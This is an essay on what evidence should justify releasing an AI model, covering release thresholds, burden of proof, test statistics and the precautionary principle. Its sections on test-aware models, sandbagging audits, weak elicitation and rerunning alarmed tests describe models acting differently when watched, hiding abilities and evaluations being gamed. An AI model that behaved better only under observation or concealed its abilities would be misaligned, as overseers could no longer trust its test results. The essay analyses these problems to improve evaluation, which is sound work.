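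Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for cancer. Experts examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, the original study reported tumors in 20 of 50 rats. A 1980 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27, and a 1990 review for the paper industry found them in 9. The seven pathologists in the last review disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as a tumor risks needless regulation, while counting none risks harm to the public. Experimenters often deal with this by hiding which animals received the chemical, but here visible liver damage would have revealed which rats got the higher doses.

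Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of error in such cases, but should not let what they want to see affect what they see. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which a scientist has done. The paper industry stood to gain from a low count, but pathologists had also adopted a new classification system in the meantime. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

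Scientists can answer part of this objection to Jeffrey's division of labor by reporting how their borderline choices affect the result. The company in the invented example could tell its release board that the model broke into the network on 9 of 40 attempts, or on 6 if the runs with the exposed password don't count. Without such reporting, an evaluator who rounds p upward to be safe may add caution that the board's 4 percent threshold already includes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

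### How a standard of proof changes behavior

The threshold treats the set of models awaiting a decision as fixed. Kaplow argues that a legal standard should also reflect how people behave in anticipation of it. When courts punish past acts, a lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones because innocent people run a greater risk of punishment.

Suppose a factory saves $105 by dumping waste in a river, and the waste does $300 of harm. If a lower standard of proof raises the penalty the factory can expect from $100 to $110, it stops dumping, and society gains $195. But other factories might respond to the same change by giving up useful work that a court could mistake for dumping. The best standard depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their behavior, and on how much society gains or loses when they do. It doesn't depend directly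 on how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty.

A higher standard of proof makes each innocent defendant less likely to be convicted, but if it deters less crime, the police will investigate more crimes and bring more innocent people to court. Kaplow thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that more innocent people would be punished overall.

He treats licenses and drug approvals differently, because they decide whether someone may do something in the future. The right threshold depends on how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and what would be lost by granting or refusing permission. This is essentially the release threshold. For example, an examiner should want more confidence before licensing someone to drive a truck full of hazardous chemicals than before licensing an ordinary driver.

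Many licensing decisions also affect what companies do before they apply. The standard for approving drugs, for example, influences which drugs companies develop. A release standard for AI could similarly lead developers to build models that they can show to be safe, or to abandon useful models because the testing would cost too much. It could also affect whether they look for danger. If a company must withhold a model after an alarming result but may release one it never tested, it has a reason not to test. Placing the burden of proof on the company removes that reason, because missing evidence then counts against release.

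### Why the developer might carry the burden

In Kaplow's model of licensing, the default hardly matters, because the tribunal compares the evidence with the threshold and uses the default only to break exact ties. In practice the burden of proof matters more, because somebody has to produce the evidence and p may be impossible to estimate.

In *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023), a post on forums about AI risk and charity, Akash criticized the idea that everyone should assume a model is safe if outside evaluators look for danger and find none. Akash proposed that developers should have to submit evidence of safety to a government body for review, much as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). NTIA, a US government agency, likewise said in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the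 systems work as claimed.

One argument for making the developer prove safety in advance is that the developer creates the risk. But creating the risk is a better reason to make the developer pay for any harm. If an outside laboratory had all the evidence and the developer had none, it would make little sense to ask the developer for proof, even though the developer created the risk.

The developer also gains from release. If it can't release a model until it shows the model is safe, it has a strong reason to gather the evidence. But the same motive makes it likely to accept weak evidence, so someone else should judge whether the evidence is good enough.

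The developer already holds much of the evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes companies' testing and safety practices as often highly opaque. This is a weaker reason to put the burden of proof on the developer than it seems, because a rule could instead require the company to open its records, as Congress did with schools in the special education case.

However, disclosure can't supply the results of tests that nobody has run. The developer can usually run them most cheaply, since it has the model, the engineers who built it and the computers. This seems the strongest of the four reasons, but it has exceptions. A hospital knows more than the developer about how its doctors will use a model, and a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon.

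These are mainly reasons for the developer to produce the evidence. Whether it should also lose when the evidence is inconclusive depends on D and S. If a false clearance would be much worse, withholding the model is the safer default. If a false alarm would be worse, as it might be for a model that finds security flaws and can do little damage, the developer could still have to run the tests while its critics had to show that the model was dangerous.

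### Objections to making developers prove safety

One commenter objected that Akash's proposal, read literally, would ban AI development, because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe. That would follow if proof meant certainty, but Akash asked for evidence. With a 4 percent threshold, a developer would need to show only that the chance of danger was below that level.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm and that developers show their risk is below it. Its illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. By the threshold formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if a false clearance is 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A limit that low could amount to a ban if no available test can show that the risk is below it.

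It is also unclear what would count as adequate evidence. The same commenter feared that companies would either submit a 6,000-page document that only a large firm could afford to write, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur. *Affirmative safety* suggested evidence from a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans. But it conceded that research on internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

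Developers have since made progress on limited claims. Google DeepMind has argued in a safety case that scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, could not cause severe harm when Google uses the model internally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that this argument relies partly on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. According to the paper, no known safety case claims that a model is so well aligned that it could not cause harm in any setting. Researchers can therefore describe what evidence would show that a model is safe for a specific use, but not yet what evidence would show that it is safe for every use.

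Another commenter worried that strict rules would hold back a careful company and let a less careful one overtake it. The threshold can account for this through D, which is smaller if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, because withholding this one then prevents less harm. But every company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they all release. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that competition already rewards companies for racing ahead at the expense of safety. A rule that binds every developer in a country would prevent such a race among them, but not with companies abroad. The objection is stronger when rivals are close behind and careless, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to exaggerate both.

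### Who estimates the losses

The same difficulty affects every use of the threshold, because people with a stake in the decision estimate D and S. Suppose a company and a critic agree that a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and both apply the formula correctly. The company thinks a false clearance would be 24 times as bad as a false alarm and wants to release the model, while the critic thinks it would be 999 times as bad and wants to withhold the model.

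Either of them could also change the ratio after seeing the evidence. If a new test raised the chance of danger to 9 percent, the company could still justify release by deciding that a false clearance was only nine times as bad, which would raise the threshold to 10 percent. If the evidence was reassuring, the critic could imagine a worse disaster. This argument often comes up in disputes over the precautionary principle.

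Committing to a ratio before testing would prevent such changes, but someone would still have to choose it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem the inconsistent ways developers decide what risk is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* would leave the limits to regulators, but a regulator may worry more about being blamed for a disaster it allowed than about the benefits it delayed. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their estimates. That would give them a reason to take D seriously, but only up to the amount they could pay. An insurer bankrupted by $10 billion in claims would lose no more in a disaster a thousand times larger.

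## How much a clean test result proves

Using the release threshold requires a value for p, the probability that the model is dangerous, and much of the evidence about p comes from tests. Suppose a company claims that its model can't break into an office network. If the model gets in once, and nobody finds a fault in the test, the claim is false. If it fails 40 times, it might still succeed on the 41st attempt, or on its first attempt against a different network. More failed attempts make the claim more credible and can put an upper limit on the model's likely success rate, but no number of them proves the claim.

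### The rule of three

Call any dangerous result a failure, and let f be the chance of a failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The larger f is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5 percent chance, which gives

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so nf is about 3 and

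f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 40 clean runs, that bound is about 7 percent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $300,000 at $10 a run. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the testers would need about 17,000 more clean runs to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

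"95 percent confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test. Even a low rate can mean many failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks and handles a million tasks a day fails about 100 times a day.

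### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of another 10,000. Critical aircraft systems often have to average less than one failure in a billion hours. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

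Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait over a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years. Slow systems are an exception, because if a program receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. AI models share features with both cases, since testers can run many copies in parallel but a popular model also handles an enormous number of requests.

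*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the exact form of the rule of three to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles when the paper came out. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. Testing is therefore much more useful for common harms than for rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes people fear from AI.

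*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones 2025), a mailing-list message, quotes Strigini as agreeing with the mileage argument, provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence. Engineers can provide other evidence by building a structure to bear far more than its normal load, keeping the design simple, or changing a trusted design only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini thought that these methods worked less well for software, which tends to fail on odd combinations of events rather than under a measurable load. The methods seem to offer even less for large AI models, which are not simple and can differ a lot between generations.

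A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for the claim that the next one will be safe. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that had released ten models without a disaster could claim 11/12, leaving about an 8 percent chance that the next release goes wrong. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who is confident of extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly as confident before the testing began. So when a company claims that a risk is tiny, most of the support has to come from something other than clean tests.

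### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A failure rate is not the probability that a model is dangerous. To estimate that probability from a test result, we need to know how often dangerous models and safe models each produce that result.

Suppose a test clears 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, and that 10 percent of models like this one are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a model with one clean result is dangerous:

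(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.83 ≈ 2.4 percent

A safe model is 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clean result, so the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 4.5. An alarm would have raised the chance of danger to about 47 percent.

A clean result is evidence that the model isn't dangerous, because the test would probably have caught a dangerous one, despite the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Whenever an alarm would raise the probability of danger, a clean result has to lower it. In this example, there is a 17 percent chance of an alarm, which would raise the probability of danger from 10 percent to 47 percent, and an 83 percent chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 2.4 percent. Weighted by those chances, 47 percent and 2.4 percent average to the original 10 percent. So a critic who would treat an alarm as proof of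 danger can't dismiss a clean result entirely, and a company that relies on clean results can't dismiss alarms from the same test as noise.

An alarm and a clean result don't have to carry equal weight. If a test never raised an alarm about a safe model but caught only 5 percent of dangerous ones, an alarm would prove the model dangerous. A clean result would lower the chance of danger only from 10 to about 9.5 percent, so the critic would be right to give it little weight.

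When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence against a model that would have caused visible trouble within weeks, but it is weak evidence if the harmful behavior would be rare, slow or hard to notice.

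### Rerunning only the alarms

Now suppose the company reruns the test whenever it raises an alarm, up to two more times, and accepts the first clean result. It never reruns a clean result. If each run is independent, 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are dangerous, would come out like this:

| Outcome | Safe models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean on the first run | 8,100 | 200 | 2.4% |
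| Clean on the second run | 810 | 160 | 16.5% |
| Clean on the third run | 81 | 128 | 61.2% |
| Three alarms | 9 | 512 | 98.3% |

The company clears 99.9 percent of the safe models and 48.8 percent of the dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio of a reported pass falls from 4.5 to about 2.05. Of the 9,479 models it clears, 488 are dangerous, or about 5.1 percent, which is above the 4 percent threshold worked out earlier. If the release board hears only that a model passed, it will calculate a 2.4 percent chance that the model is dangerous and wrongly conclude that it meets the threshold.

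Rerunning the test after an alarm is sensible, since slightly more than half of first alarms are false, but it is a mistake to discard the first alarm. If the board knew that a model had raised one alarm and then passed, it could use the 16.5 percent in the second row and withhold the model.

A company could also openly defend the practice as a way to avoid false alarms. Compared with a single run, it clears 891 more safe models and 288 more dangerous ones. But at the ratio behind the 4 percent threshold, where a false clearance is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the 288 additional false clearances do almost eight times as much harm as the 891 false alarms would have done.

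The same trick works in the other direction. A campaigner might rerun a clean test up to twice and publish the first alarm. Readers who thought the alarm came from a single run would put the chance of danger at 47 percent, when it would be about 29 percent.

A fairer rule is to test every model three times and accept the majority result. This clears 97.2 percent of safe models and 10.4 percent of dangerous ones, and only about 1.2 percent of the models it clears are dangerous. It also raises fewer false alarms than a single run. But it takes 30,000 runs to test the 10,000 models, compared with about 12,400 when the company repeats the test only after an alarm.

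### When repeated tests share a mistake

All of this arithmetic assumes that, for a given model, an error on one run doesn't make an error on the next more likely, but in practice it often does. A broken tool that causes one false clean result will cause another when the test is rerun. In the extreme case, every rerun repeats the first result, so the company learns no more from three runs than from one. Selective rerunning then does no harm either, because a rerun never turns an alarm into a clean result.

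Partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose that one in ten dangerous models always passes because the test doesn't cover its dangerous capability. Even if every safe model passed endless reruns and every other dangerous model eventually failed, about 1.1 percent of the models that passed would still be dangerous. Rerunning this test could therefore meet a 4 percent threshold, but meeting a 0.1 percent threshold would require a different kind of test.

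Different tests can also miss the same problems. Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Experiments showed some improvement, but much less than independent errors would have produced. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong as well. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at very low failure rates, because that would take the same impossible amount of testing. Two clean results from AI tests that one team built with the same tools therefore deserve less than twice the weight of one. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and 30,000 rewordings of one hacking puzzle are not independent.

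### Models that recognize a test

Test results predict behavior in use only if the test resembles use. AI models complicate this in an unusual way because many can distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Chinese models had almost none of this ability until recently, but Chow (2026)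 reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they came close to American ones within a few months.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so the scores indicate the most a model is likely to notice without being asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and evidence from Nayan and colleagues that noticing a test and acting on it are separate abilities.

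At least one recent model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

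If those rates held generally, they would greatly affect how much a clean record proves. A model that cheats 34 percent of the time when it doesn't know it is in a test has about a 1.6 percent chance of getting through ten independent runs without cheating. Ten clean runs would therefore be about 64 times as probable from a model that never cheats. If the same model is warned that it is in a test and cheats 7 percent of the time, its chance of ten clean runs rises to 48 percent, and a model that never cheats would be only about twice as likely to produce them.

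Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that it always improves a model's behavior.

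Interpreting a clean test result requires measuring how much, and in which direction, a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, and such measurements are scarce. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43 percent of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior had changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

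In the earlier example, if half of the dangerous models recognized the test and behaved like safe ones, the test would clear 55 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent. The likelihood ratio of a clean result would fall from 4.5 to about 1.6, and the chance of danger after a pass would be 6.4 percent. If all the dangerous models did this, the ratio would be 1, and the chance of danger after a pass would stay at 10 percent.

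### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

A clean result can also mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and can involve giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI testing group, that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with a better setup. The paper argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out the setup.

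A model might be able to break into a network on 30 percent of attempts with good tools but only 2 percent with the tools it gets in the test. It would then have about a 45 percent chance of failing 40 times in a row in the test, compared with less than one in a million if it had good tools. The rule of three would still give a correct upper bound of about 7 percent on its success rate, but only with the test's tools, and an attacker might have better ones.

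Weak elicitation mostly causes false clearances, since poor tools can miss an ability but can't create one. A company that wants a low score has little reason to keep improving the setup after it gets one, so scrutiny can be selective even if no one reruns a test. Skilled and motivated testers can miss things too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators had to say which of five models were hiding abilities. They classified one correctly at first and two after they received more access.

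*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research, and concludes that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Outside testers also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR hadn't missed a useful tool or technique, and that there was no reason to think the model was especially likely to hide its abilities.

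## The dispute over the precautionary principle

When tests leave the probability of danger very uncertain, a release board has no reliable p to compare with its threshold. Environmental regulators have long had the same problem with pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Many turned to the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". German environmental policy rested on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s, and at least 14 international documents contained some version of it by the early 2000s, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003). The versions differ in who bears the burden of proof and what they have to prove.

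### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of proof for regulating but leaves the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity. They must still point to a serious threat, and the activity continues in the meantime.

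In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their *Wingspread Statement* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of the activity. It does not specify how strong the proof must be.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. Regulators who invoke the principle may require the producer to prove that there is no danger, but only case by case. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting,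 and review their measures as the science develops.

Writers usually call the Rio version weak, because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The strong form bars an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the proponent need not show this with certainty, so a strong version with a low standard of proof could be quite permissive.

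Lawyers have begun to apply both forms to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the burden should move to AI developers because they ought to understand their products before selling them. It also describes a weaker reading, under which the principle permits governments to regulate without requiring them to. That reading could still help a country defend its AI rules against claims under international economic law.

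### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, but a useful one because some people reject it. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He rejects the strong form because precautions carry risks too, so it would forbid both nuclear power and a ban on it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which nobody can show is safe.

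His other examples have the same structure. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force local water systems to close and that people would then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones.

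Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they look at only one of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, tend to think of nature as safe, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. People may also focus on a risk out of self-interest. He says that European farmers invoked precaution to hold back American competitors, who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

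Some defenders of the principle reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the harm from a new chemical should count for more than the benefits lost by banning it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that a ban is an action too, so the government causes whatever harm follows from it. Others would apply the principle only to threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence, but Steel points out that there may be that much evidence for the harms of the precaution too.

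### Choosing the best worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the principle to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. *'We simply do not know'*, a later paper by Sunstein, quotes his example, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the maximin choice is B.

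As a general rule, maximin is too timid. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the 7 or 6, giving up a possible 8 points to avoid losing one. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin applies only if

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
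- the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome; and
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner's conditions avoid Sunstein's contradiction, because a precaution that could itself end in disaster doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. But Steel objects that they make the decision too easy. Nearly any sensible rule would justify avoiding a possible catastrophe at almost no cost. The conditions are little help with expensive precautions, which are the kind people argue about.

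Sunstein has become more sympathetic to maximin. In *Maximin* (2020) he still called it a terrible idea for most regulation, but found it attractive under certain conditions. In *‘We simply do not know’* he suggests comparing how much worse the worst case is under the riskier option with how much the cautious option gives up. For example, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish if society can easily bear the loss. That judgment requires a rough idea of the stakes but no probabilities.

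### Holding the precaution to the same test

Steel keeps a broader principle but limits how people can use it. Any version of it has to specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution follows. He also requires consistency, so the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. If several precautions pass, he chooses the cheapest on grounds of efficiency.

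The rule "ban anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe" fails Steel's test. An AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, so the rule bans the model. But without the model, researchers might fail to find a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, so the rule also forbids the ban.

Another version of the rule replaces "might possibly cause" with "would cause, according to credible scientific evidence". If tests show that the model gives real help to weapon makers, and nobody has comparable evidence that a vaccine depends on it, this version supports a ban without contradicting itself. If there is good evidence for both dangers, regulators can look for a milder measure, such as limiting access to biologists whose identity they have checked.

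Consistency protects against selective scrutiny because it makes people apply the same standard of proof to the danger of a technology and the danger of restricting it. But it can't settle every dispute. In Steel's method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, users first choose a safety target and then adopt the least demanding evidence requirement that gives consistent advice. Someone who wants a ban can still choose a very ambitious target, much as a company setting a release threshold can choose a convenient ratio of losses.

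### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI Snake Oil*, hold that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. They conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on such estimates. Tokson (2024), who argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators should use maximin, replies that experts can make rough estimates. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. Gardiner's rule applies only when reliable probabilities are missing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's premise supports the use of maximin, and Tokson's reply weakens his own case for it.

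In practice, people may know a range of probabilities. The exact probability then matters only if the threshold for withholding a model lies inside that range. If reviewers agree only that a model has a 1 to 5 percent chance of being dangerous, a board with a threshold of 0.1 percent should withhold it, and one with a threshold of 10 percent should release it. Caution can also be justified when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving worse outcomes extra weight, even in that case, is a better basis for the precautionary principle.

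Extinction is plainly unacceptable. To show that the threat is credible, Tokson points to AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks, systems that have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and species that died out when a more capable one arrived. These loose analogies would be a poor basis for a precise probability, but they are better evidence that the threat is credible, which is all this condition requires.

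The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. *'We simply do not know'* warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A defender could reply that no gain makes up for a risk of extinction, but this would give every other credible threat of extinction an equal claim on resources, and a society that spent all it had on one would have nothing left for the rest. The gains from AI might also include protection against other catastrophes.

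In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution must also guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen. Measures such as safety testing require little sacrifice, but they don't guarantee this. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would come closer to a guarantee, but it would require a large sacrifice. AI therefore seems to meet Gardiner's conditions only in part, and anyone arguing for a precaution that requires a large sacrifice has to compare the stakes.

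### Past technologies and irreversible mistakes

Critics who worry about innovation argue that a strong precautionary principle would have blocked many valuable technologies, because nobody could have shown in advance that they were safe. People often learn how to make a technology safe by using it. The principle's history gives this argument some support. Genetically modified crops and nuclear power were once standard examples of technologies that called for maximin, and *‘We simply do not know’* says that both examples now look badly out of date. Delay also does harm if it keeps cheap and nutritious crops from people who are short of food.

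*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American think tank AEI, recommends rules for particular uses of AI and ways of redressing harm when it occurs. Under this approach, a developer can usually go ahead without first proving safety.

Supporters of precaution have their own examples, such as asbestos, which stayed in use for years while people waited for proof that it caused lung disease. The proof came too late to protect many of them. Both sides choose their examples in hindsight. To judge a standard of proof, we would need to know how many harmful technologies it stops and how many useful ones it blocks, but no one can count the useful technologies that were never built. A run of successes can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

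Counting lost benefits can change which choice looks cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. He values the harm to the animals at −5 and the death of the lake at −12.

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
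| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. An alternative rule, minimax regret, is to minimize how far a choice could fall short of the best one available. Adding the chemical could be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could be 7 worse than adding it, so this rule favors adding it. Hansson prefers maximin as a reading of precaution, but others prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to benefits that people would miss out on.

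The main reply to the innovation argument is that some mistakes are irreversible. A government that delays a safe technology can later allow it, but nobody can undo an extinction or compensate its victims. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a drug. The reply therefore depends on a difference in scale, because society can recover from a delay and later generations still get the technology. This is a good argument for a temporary delay during which people learn something, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

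### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments that regulate AI early may write useless or harmful rules because they know too little about the risks. If they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before the rules are in place. People who work on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma.

The dispute came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by seventeen researchers, makes a more careful case, asking for a high standard of evidence if a policy is "highly committal". This fits the expected-cost reasoning behind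 the release threshold, since a more costly rule needs a stronger justification.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a demand for evidence can also be a way to stall. They present Lofgren's letter, a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. All three call for more evidence before anyone acts. S. J. Green, a research director at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign to delay action on smoking. After breaking with the company, he called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

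The comparison shows that the tactic exists, but not that people who ask for evidence about AI are using it. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence alike. The evidence also differs, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor testified, that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article didn't list. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties justify checking the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong.

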